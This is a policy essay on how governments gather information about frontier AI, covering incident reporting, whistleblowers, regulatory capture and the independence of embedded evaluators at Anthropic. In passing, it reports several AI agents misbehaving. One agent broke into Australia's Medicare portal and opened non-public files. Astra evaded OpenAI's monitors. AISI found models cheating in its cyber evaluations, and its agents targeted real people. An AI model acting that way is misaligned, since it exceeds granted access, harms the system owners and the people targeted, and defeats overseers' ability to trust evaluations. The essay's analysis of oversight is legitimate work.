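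### Reports and incident notices

Mandatory reporting gives officials information even when a developer would not volunteer it. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Voluntary testing often starts shortly before release, which may be long after a company has begun using the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggested that companies tell government agencies about a system's abilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally.

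Developers still choose what to put in these reports, though they can disclose a lot, including unfavorable findings. The GPT-6 Astra system card discloses that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI also announced in August, based on its own tests, that Astra might reach the highest level on its cyber risk scale. But a system card can change soon after an official has read it. OpenAI amended this one on three dates in September, in one case to correct health scores distorted by a faulty setting. An office without AI specialists would struggle to notice that a developer had left out an important test.

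Incident notices are narrower and have deadlines. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

A government can go months without hearing of an AI incident, even one on its own website. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly confirmed the incident later that month.

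Until somebody noticed the intrusion, officials had no reason to look for the security flaw the agent had used, check which files it had opened, or ask whether it had accessed other systems. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart, AISI, had announced in May that the two would share research findings. But the institute's expertise could not help with an incident that nobody had told the government about.

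A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner, depending on when in August OpenAI discovered it. The government would still have waited at least 47 days, because OpenAI didn't know either for most of that time. To shorten that wait, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents and keep records good enough to reveal a break-in quickly. The Australian government could also have caught the intruder itself, since it owned the portal.

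Existing American laws might not have required any notice. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, and an agent reading health statistics probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, the notice would go to an office in California rather than to the government whose files the agent had opened.

### Binding requests for information

A regulator that can demand information can choose the questions. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also set a deadline and fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The fine can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first binding requests that month.

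Outsiders can't easily judge how much the European Commission learned from asking AI companies about their models, because the EU AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. If a company's answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can check them by testing the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so.

Requests for information fail if officials don't know what to ask about or if the company doesn't know the answer. If someone had asked OpenAI in July to list every government system that its agents had entered without permission, the company could honestly have left out Medicare.

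### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that a company knows and would rather not report. But employees may not know whom in government to tell, or may fear losing their jobs. Insiders described unreleased models to the journalist Mills, but officials who read the article learned only what other readers did and had no way to question the sources. Money can also keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

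SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of a hidden break-in might have to rely on other laws. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

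A whistleblower may be wrong or know only part of what happened, so the agency that receives a tip needs people who can assess it. It also helps if the agency can demand documents, because officials can then use the tip to decide what to ask and require the company to answer.

### The state's own research

AISI tested the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without needing permission. It assessed another, Kimi K3, jointly with the American centre. These tests give officials a rough idea of what closed models could do some months earlier. But AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in closed models' cyber skills.

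Tests like Zero Energy need little computing power. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. But setting too low a limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, can produce the wrong result. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. In an earlier series of cyber tests, AISI had set a limit of 2.5 million, which would cost about $6 at the same price per token. With that limit, AISI would probably have reported that the model couldn't break in. Finding people who can spend five months building a realistic network is harder than paying for test runs, and so is obtaining the computing power for research that involves training models as well as testing them.

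Expertise also goes out of date. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised AISI's finding that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Two models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A minister who read only the December summary would have prepared for much slower change.

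### Understanding and action

Understanding should help governments avoid bad rules. Amodei argues that regulators who lack information often write ineffective and burdensome rules. He therefore wanted developers to disclose their safety practices first, so that legislators could use the evidence to aim later laws at the most serious risks. This position suited developers, since disclosure costs less than most other duties, but the events of 2026 partly support it. A law that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered AISI's July incident. Legislators who know about that incident can write a law that also covers testing and internal use.

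Good information can also prevent overreaction. The NCSC told organisations to act urgently after Zero Energy, but also said that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. A minister who had seen only the headlines might have concluded that it did.

Waiting for better evidence has a cost, however. Amodei himself now worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

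Officials can also understand a danger and still not act on it, whether they are ministers or technical specialists. Haigh admitted that none of the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy was new. Organisations had known for years that they should update their software and take old systems offline, and many hadn't done it. On 21 July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days later its agents, which had open internet access and no one watching them, began to target real people. The institute later conceded that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

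Ministers may also lack the legal power to act, or may fear the cost. AISI's public report on AI trends deliberately makes no policy recommendations. That probably helps the institute keep its reputation for neutrality, but someone else has to decide how to respond to the findings.

Understanding improves the rules governments choose to make, but doesn't ensure that they make any. How much they need to understand depends on the rule. To block a release because of a test result, officials should know whether the test was sound, whether the safeguards would hold, and what the public would lose by waiting. They need to know far less to require developers to keep records of what their agents do, tell the victims of a break-in promptly, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Limited understanding is a good reason to be cautious about blocking releases, but a poor one for postponing reporting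 rules, since reporting helps governments learn.

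## Does learning from industry make regulators dependent on it?

Governments learn about closed models mostly from voluntary tests, company reports and people who have worked for developers. All of these bring officials closer to companies they may have to restrain. A pessimist could argue that a government has to choose between knowing enough and judging fairly:

1. Good rules for frontier AI need inside knowledge of the systems and of how developers handle them.
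2. People who work for the developers hold most of that knowledge.
3. A government can get it only by keeping the companies' goodwill, hiring their staff or working closely with them.
4. Goodwill, hiring and close contact tilt officials' judgement towards the companies.

Regulators need far more inside knowledge to block a release than to write a reporting rule. Insiders know the most about closed models, though even OpenAI took weeks to learn of the Medicare break-in.

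A government can compel developers by law to answer its questions, as the EU does, instead of relying on their goodwill. But it still needs staff who understand the answers, and most people who can do that have either worked for a developer or could easily get a job with one. A law can't remove the need to hire these people as easily as it can remove the need for goodwill.

The remaining claim is that closeness to industry biases regulators' judgement. Companies may slant what they tell officials, or officials may come to want what the companies want. Economists have a good model of slanted advice, and several studies have looked for bias among officials.

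### Advice from an interested party

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a different decision. In the version of the model below, the decision-maker is a regulator and the expert is an AI company.

In a simple example, an AI model's risk is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the company knows this number. The regulator wants to estimate it accurately, but the company wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 too low. The company doesn't want a disastrous model to pass as harmless, perhaps because it would suffer from the disaster too. The regulator knows what the company wants.

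The company can't credibly report its exact risk. If the regulator believed its reports, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the company would report 0.4, and so on until the reports carried no information.

But the company can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator estimates 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7. If it says "above", the regulator estimates 0.85. A company with a risk of 0.75 wants an estimate of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "above". A company with a risk of exactly 0.7 wants an estimate of 0.6, which is equally far from both. The dividing line therefore has to be at 0.7, because with any other line some companies would gain by lying.

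If the company wants the estimate to be b lower than the truth, a single dividing line has to be at 0.5 + 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the line reaches 1. The company would then say "below" whatever the risk was, so its advice would convey no information.

The usual measure of the regulator's error is the average squared gap between its estimate and the truth. For a bias of 0.1, this is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031.

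| Company's bias | The most it can credibly say | Regulator's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Which of three ranges the risk is in | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | Above or below 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Above or below 0.9 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083, the same as with no advice |
| Any, with verified facts | The exact risk | 0 |

A regulator should listen to a company with a modest bias, because the company's advice removes almost two thirds of the error. The regulator allows for the bias, so it doesn't underestimate the risk on average. But it has to treat a risk of 0.05 and a risk of 0.65 alike, which makes it too strict with the lower-risk company and too lenient with the higher-risk one.

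Officials can keep talking to companies and become less dependent on them, provided they can check enough of what they hear. Suppose the company's bias is 0.1 and the regulator can check half of its claims, chosen at random after the company has made them. The regulator's error then falls from 0.031 to about 0.015, slightly lower than if the company's bias had halved.

The company also gains when the regulator knows the facts. The average squared distance between the regulator's estimate and the one the company wants is then 0.01, compared with 0.041 when the regulator relies on the company's advice. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers this year to give the American testing centre more money and support. This gain may be one reason, although a company could also want a well-funded tester that it hopes to influence.

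A company may also be able to prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one by Grossman and Milgrom, in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie. In the simplest version, the company with the lowest risk publishes its proof, so the regulator assumes the silent ones are riskier. The next safest company then publishes too, and so on until only the most dangerous has a reason to say nothing. This works only if the regulator knows that the company has the evidence. A developer that never ran a test can honestly say it has no result, so a duty to run certain tests may matter more than a duty to publish the results.

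The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes the company knows the risk exactly, but frontier developers are often surprised by their own systems. It also assumes the regulator knows how biased the company is, which people dispute in practice. The two interact only once, so the company has no reputation for honesty to protect, and no rival contradicts it. The regulator has no information of its own, and adding some doesn't necessarily improve the company's advice. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, showed that an expert may tell a decision-maker less if the decision-maker already has some imperfect information.

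The most important limitation is that the regulator in this model always wants the truth, so the model doesn't cover officials who also want a job in the industry they regulate.

### Officials who want a job in the industry

In Laffont and Tirole's theory, an official might hide evidence to help a company in the hope of working there. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, looked for similar behavior among American patent examiners. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, usually after corresponding with the inventor's law firm, and many later join such firms for better pay.

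Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firms that later hired them than for other firms. The overall grant rate was 63%. The patent office assigns applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners couldn't produce this result by picking a favourite firm's best applications.

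Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, which might have hired them but didn't. This suggests that they weren't simply joining firms whose work had impressed them. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near the universities where they had studied, but those who stayed at the patent office did not. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents.

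This is good evidence that the hope of a job can bias a regulator's decisions. It doesn't show that anyone made a deal, because the data would look the same if examiners had merely avoided annoying possible employers. A ban on hiring regulators from industry wouldn't have helped, because most of the examiners had come straight from university and were influenced by firms they hoped to join.

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, found nearly the opposite. An SEC lawyer who wants a private job might go easy on defendants, or she might try to impress law firms by beating them. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

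In cases with monetary damages, these lawyers won larger sums than their colleagues. They were no more or less likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge a chief executive. But lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier cases.

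On some measures, however, lawyers who joined specialist firms had been more lenient if they were based in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Law firms may have hired some of these lawyers more for their contacts than for their skill.

deHaan and colleagues could study only the cases that the SEC filed, because it doesn't publish data on companies that it investigated and let go. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour would probably do it at that earlier stage, when fewer people would notice. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

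In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the results of SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those of other SEC lawyers. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that governments should worry more about where officials hope to go next than about where they used to work.

The SEC literature as a whole doesn't settle the question. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) concludes that whether moves between regulators and industry look desirable can depend on the agency.

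The effect of wanting an industry job probably also depends on the kind of decision an official makes. A government tester who finds a way to hijack an AI agent, as the American centre's team did with ChatGPT Agent, shows developers her skill, so if she wants to work for one she has a reason to look harder for flaws. An official who decides whether the agent is safe to release is more like a patent examiner, because a lenient decision pleases a possible employer and a strict one annoys it. Annoying an employer is also riskier in AI because there are only a few frontier developers. An SEC lawyer who offends one law firm can apply to many others, but an AI specialist who offends three developers may have offended half of her potential employers.

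### Boeing and the banks

Regulators can also become dependent by letting a company do some of their work. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

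Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. False readings activated it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Congressional investigators found that Boeing hadn't told the FAA about the test pilot's experience. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who were deciding how much training airline pilots needed.

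FAA officials relied on Boeing to tell them what was dangerous, and the company left out something important. This could have happened even if no official liked Boeing or wanted a job there. The case is close to Crawford and Sobel's problem, except that Boeing's silence did far more harm than a slightly vague report would have.

Delegation can work. The FAA used it for decades while flying became extremely safe, partly because most of a new airliner resembles earlier airliners that engineers understand well. But MCAS was new to the 737, and FAA officials didn't understand it well enough to know what they were leaving to Boeing. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical new features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people would respond to them. Almost everything important about a new frontier AI model is new, so by that standard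 governments could delegate very little of the testing.

American bank supervisors station their own staff inside the largest banks. This gives them daily access to people and documents, but they can still miss things. In 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion even though dozens of federal examiners were stationed at the bank.

Examiners may also adopt the bank's point of view. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to the banks. One employee told him that capture set in within three weeks.

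Statistical studies are more reassuring. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that earlier studies comparing bank examiners across states or over time have tended not to find capture. Interviews can make a few bad cases look typical, but statistical averages can also hide a few cases where an examiner was lenient when it mattered most.

Bank regulators limit this dependence by rotating senior examiners, often after about five years. That is longer than any government AI testing institute has existed. An AI institute could rotate its staff every year, but they would leave each company just as they had learned how its systems worked. Some developers have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would face the same difficulty.

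### Expertise that regulators and companies build together

The pessimist treats knowledge as something a company already has and a regulator must get from it. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, think most research on capture makes this mistake by treating expertise as if people created it outside politics, so that a regulator could in principle obtain a neutral supply. They argue that expertise develops partly through political processes, including arguments between regulators and industries, and always reflects somebody's values. Their example is the long effort to set standards that protect America's electricity grid from cyberattack.

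In 2023 no developer or government had a finished method for measuring whether an AI agent could take over a company network. Britain's AI Security Institute built two tests itself, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, but it needed developers' models to run on them and developers' help to switch off the models' filters. OpenAI then learned things about Astra that its own tests had missed. The institute has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. A government that refused all such contact would learn more slowly, and some of the knowledge it wanted would never be produced.

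But joint work with companies can still bias a regulator's judgement, in a way that is harder to see than a slanted briefing. If officials and company engineers spend two years developing tests for hacking, both groups may come to think of hacking as the main risk and neglect risks that would cost the company more to fix, or that matter mostly to people who weren't involved. Officials could check every result and find it accurate without noticing which risks nobody had tested for.

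Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg want researchers to broaden the study of capture as well as go beyond it, so their view allows for capture. It also shows that keeping a distance from industry can't make expertise neutral. To correct for its partners' values, an institute needs other partners, such as hospital security staff or civil liberties groups, and enough money of its own to study questions that don't interest any developer.

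### Moves between AI developers and government

Several senior people have moved from developers to governments. Jade Leung worked on AI governance at OpenAI before joining the British institute, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2026, Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

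Others have moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, on terms that barred him from lobbying the UK government for them.

These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. The British institute has published results that embarrassed companies where its senior staff used to work, such as its findings on supply-chain attacks by OpenAI's Astra. This is some evidence against bias, but it isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't see which tests the institute chose not to run. deHaan and colleagues had the same problem with cases that the SEC never filed.

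A former employee may still own shares in a developer, which is a more definite conflict of interest than an old friendship. Suppose an official owns shares worth $2 million, and delaying the company's next model would reduce their value by 5%. Recommending a delay would then cost her $100,000, which could be most of her annual salary. She can remove this conflict by selling the shares, which is easier than changing her good opinion of her former colleagues, though selling shares in a private company may take time.

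Governments can also reject people because of where they have worked. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the American centre, then dropped him within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Reports disagree about whether he had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, whereas SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes him as a director whom the administration pushed out after four days.

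If that report is right, the decision looks more like part of a quarrel with one company than an attempt to keep the centre independent. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would presumably have covered Burns's time at OpenAI too, but the reports cite only Anthropic. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

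Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned after three months. The director of the centre's parent institute then took over as acting head. The centre has had other problems, so it is unclear whether Burns would have done better. But a government that excludes people from frontier developers has few other places to find someone who knows how frontier models work.

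The patent study suggests paying more attention to where officials work after they leave government, for instance by making them wait before joining a company they have regulated. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results don't by themselves justify such a rule, since it might deter good people from entering government. A narrower rule could apply only to developers whose models the official had judged. In most industries that would leave the official plenty of other employers, but someone who had spent two years assessing frontier models might have judged models from every frontier developer.

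## Can outside evaluators be independent?

Governments that are short of specialists can let other people do some of the checking. A third-party evaluator is an organisation, neither the developer nor the regulator, that tests models or checks a developer's safety practices. It usually has no legal powers, so it depends on the developer's cooperation even more than a government does. Five questions help to show how independent it is:

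1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays it?
3. Who can end its access?
4. Who decides what it may publish?
5. What social and career ties connect its staff with the developer's?

An evaluator that is independent of a developer in one way may not be in another. It may take no money from the developer but fear losing access, or have guaranteed access but not want to embarrass a friend who works there.

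### Six desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. He wanted them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods produce AI that behaves as intended. He suggested METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

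A METR team has since started work inside Anthropic and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was redacted. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports these terms.

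Anthropic also keeps the team's work from the rest of METR, even from researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but if the six evaluators disagree with the company about a risk, they can't easily ask their colleagues for a second opinion.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological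 weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review.

OpenAI also chooses its own evaluators. Its promise to give them access is voluntary, so it can presumably end that access, and the promise leaves open who pays and who may publish. Shortly before METR arrived at Anthropic, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. If OpenAI chose METR, it would be admitting an organisation founded by a former OpenAI employee.

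### What the evaluators can't see

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, called embedded evaluators an excellent commitment, but thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. He attributes this to their desire to protect intellectual property, which even a well-meaning company would have.

METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of a model's internal parts). Few people would want evaluators to read customers' private conversations without a good reason. Withholding the architecture is harder to defend. Evaluators often look for bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, so they would want to know whether a new design lets the model do more of its reasoning in a form nobody can read.

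Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak the design. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, if an issue really justifies it. This may work well in practice, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when the evaluators need to know something, and part of their job is to check that kind of decision.

Anthropic may have kept its promise literally, since most employees of a large company can't see everything either. But an evaluator needs to know enough to find what other people have missed, not just enough to do an ordinary employee's job.

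The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could matter more than another database, because an engineer may not tell an evaluator about a rushed safety test while her manager is listening. METR has also promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its access, which will help readers judge how much weight to give its findings.

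### The case against METR

METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano led before moving to the American institute. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its staff include other former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. His best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing, and he thinks METR might have to withdraw under the same rules. He may be right,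 but "strong social ties" could also mean ordinary friendships, and METR's disclosure doesn't identify any conflict involving the six people now at Anthropic.

METR says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. It relies mostly on donations, and in August it said it had raised $71 million in six months. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

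But METR does accept free tokens from developers to run their models. Tokens are these companies' main product, and Gyges reasonably objects that an organization accepting millions of dollars' worth of them is not completely financially independent. METR could afford to pay for some of them. Ten thousand runs at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy would come to $1.7 million, about 2% of what METR raised. METR would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which nobody can buy.

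The complaint about METR's donors mostly involves Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center before METR split from it.

The American Conservative describes METR as partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Gyges, who is just as critical of METR, thinks it has mostly ended that relationship. But he found that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that Coefficient Giving had funded the programme. He suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits he can't prove it. If the $71 million includes this grant, the grant makes up about 14% of it.

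Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, ultimately help pay for METR and for alarming journalism about AI, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim but notes that Protos had not checked it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

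The family relationship, the friendships, the free tokens and the route of the RAND money are well supported. It is a guess that a donor steered money to METR to help Anthropic, or that anyone at METR softened a finding.

A foundation's stake in Anthropic would bias METR only if METR's staff feared that the foundation would punish them for a damaging report. The foundation would have a financial reason to, since with a $7 billion stake it would lose $70 million if a report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%. But a donor who is frightened of AI might just as easily reward an alarming report. Such a report might even help Anthropic, if it persuaded Congress to pass rules that Anthropic wanted, so METR can't prove its independence just by being harsh.

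METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. But METR was then reviewing a document with some extra material. It now has more access, which it could lose by criticising the company.

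Gyges's objection about access is stronger than his objection about money. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors stationed inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic can remove METR. Anthropic concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. METR used to describe its role more modestly. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". That statement was about earlier, informal pilots, but METR still can't require Anthropic to do anything.

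He also thinks that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company with thousands. This argument is weaker than he thinks, because an evaluator can learn a lot from a few well-chosen decisions, just as an accountant doesn't read every receipt. But six people can follow only a few decisions at a time, so it matters who chooses which ones.

### The billion-dollar contract

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The American Conservative instead described the $1 billion as Accenture's pay. Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for now, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* confirms, but the announcement doesn't give a price for Accenture's services. The figure of $200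 million a year is therefore a poor guide to what an audit costs.

Accenture probably doesn't need Anthropic's fees. Its revenue was $18.7 billion in a single quarter, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). Even fees of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue, but they could matter much more to Faculty, the specialist AI business that will do the work.

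Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. Since 2025 the two companies have had a partnership to bring Claude into Accenture's clients' work. A report that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales, and would be awkward to explain to clients who had installed Claude on Accenture's advice.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, frontier developers must not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. METR appears to meet all these conditions. Accenture seems to fail the one about other business, unless its work with Claude is too small to be significant.

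Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In the long term, it would prefer that the evaluators be paid from pooled or government funds. It chose a weaker funding arrangement because it considered the work urgent. That is understandable for the first year or two but would be bad as a permanent arrangement.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

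The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires some of its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

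The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

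Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to shut down.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
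| Who chooses? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The factory | A random draw |
| Who pays? | Donors, though developers supply free tokens | Anthropic | The factory | A central pool |
| Who can end access? | Anthropic | Anthropic | The factory, by hiring someone else | Not the factory |
| Who may publish? | METR, subject to redactions | Accenture, with more limited rights so far | The regulator receives the report | The regulator receives the report |
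| What ties? | Friends and former colleagues | A commercial partnership | Hope of repeat business | Less hope of repeat business |

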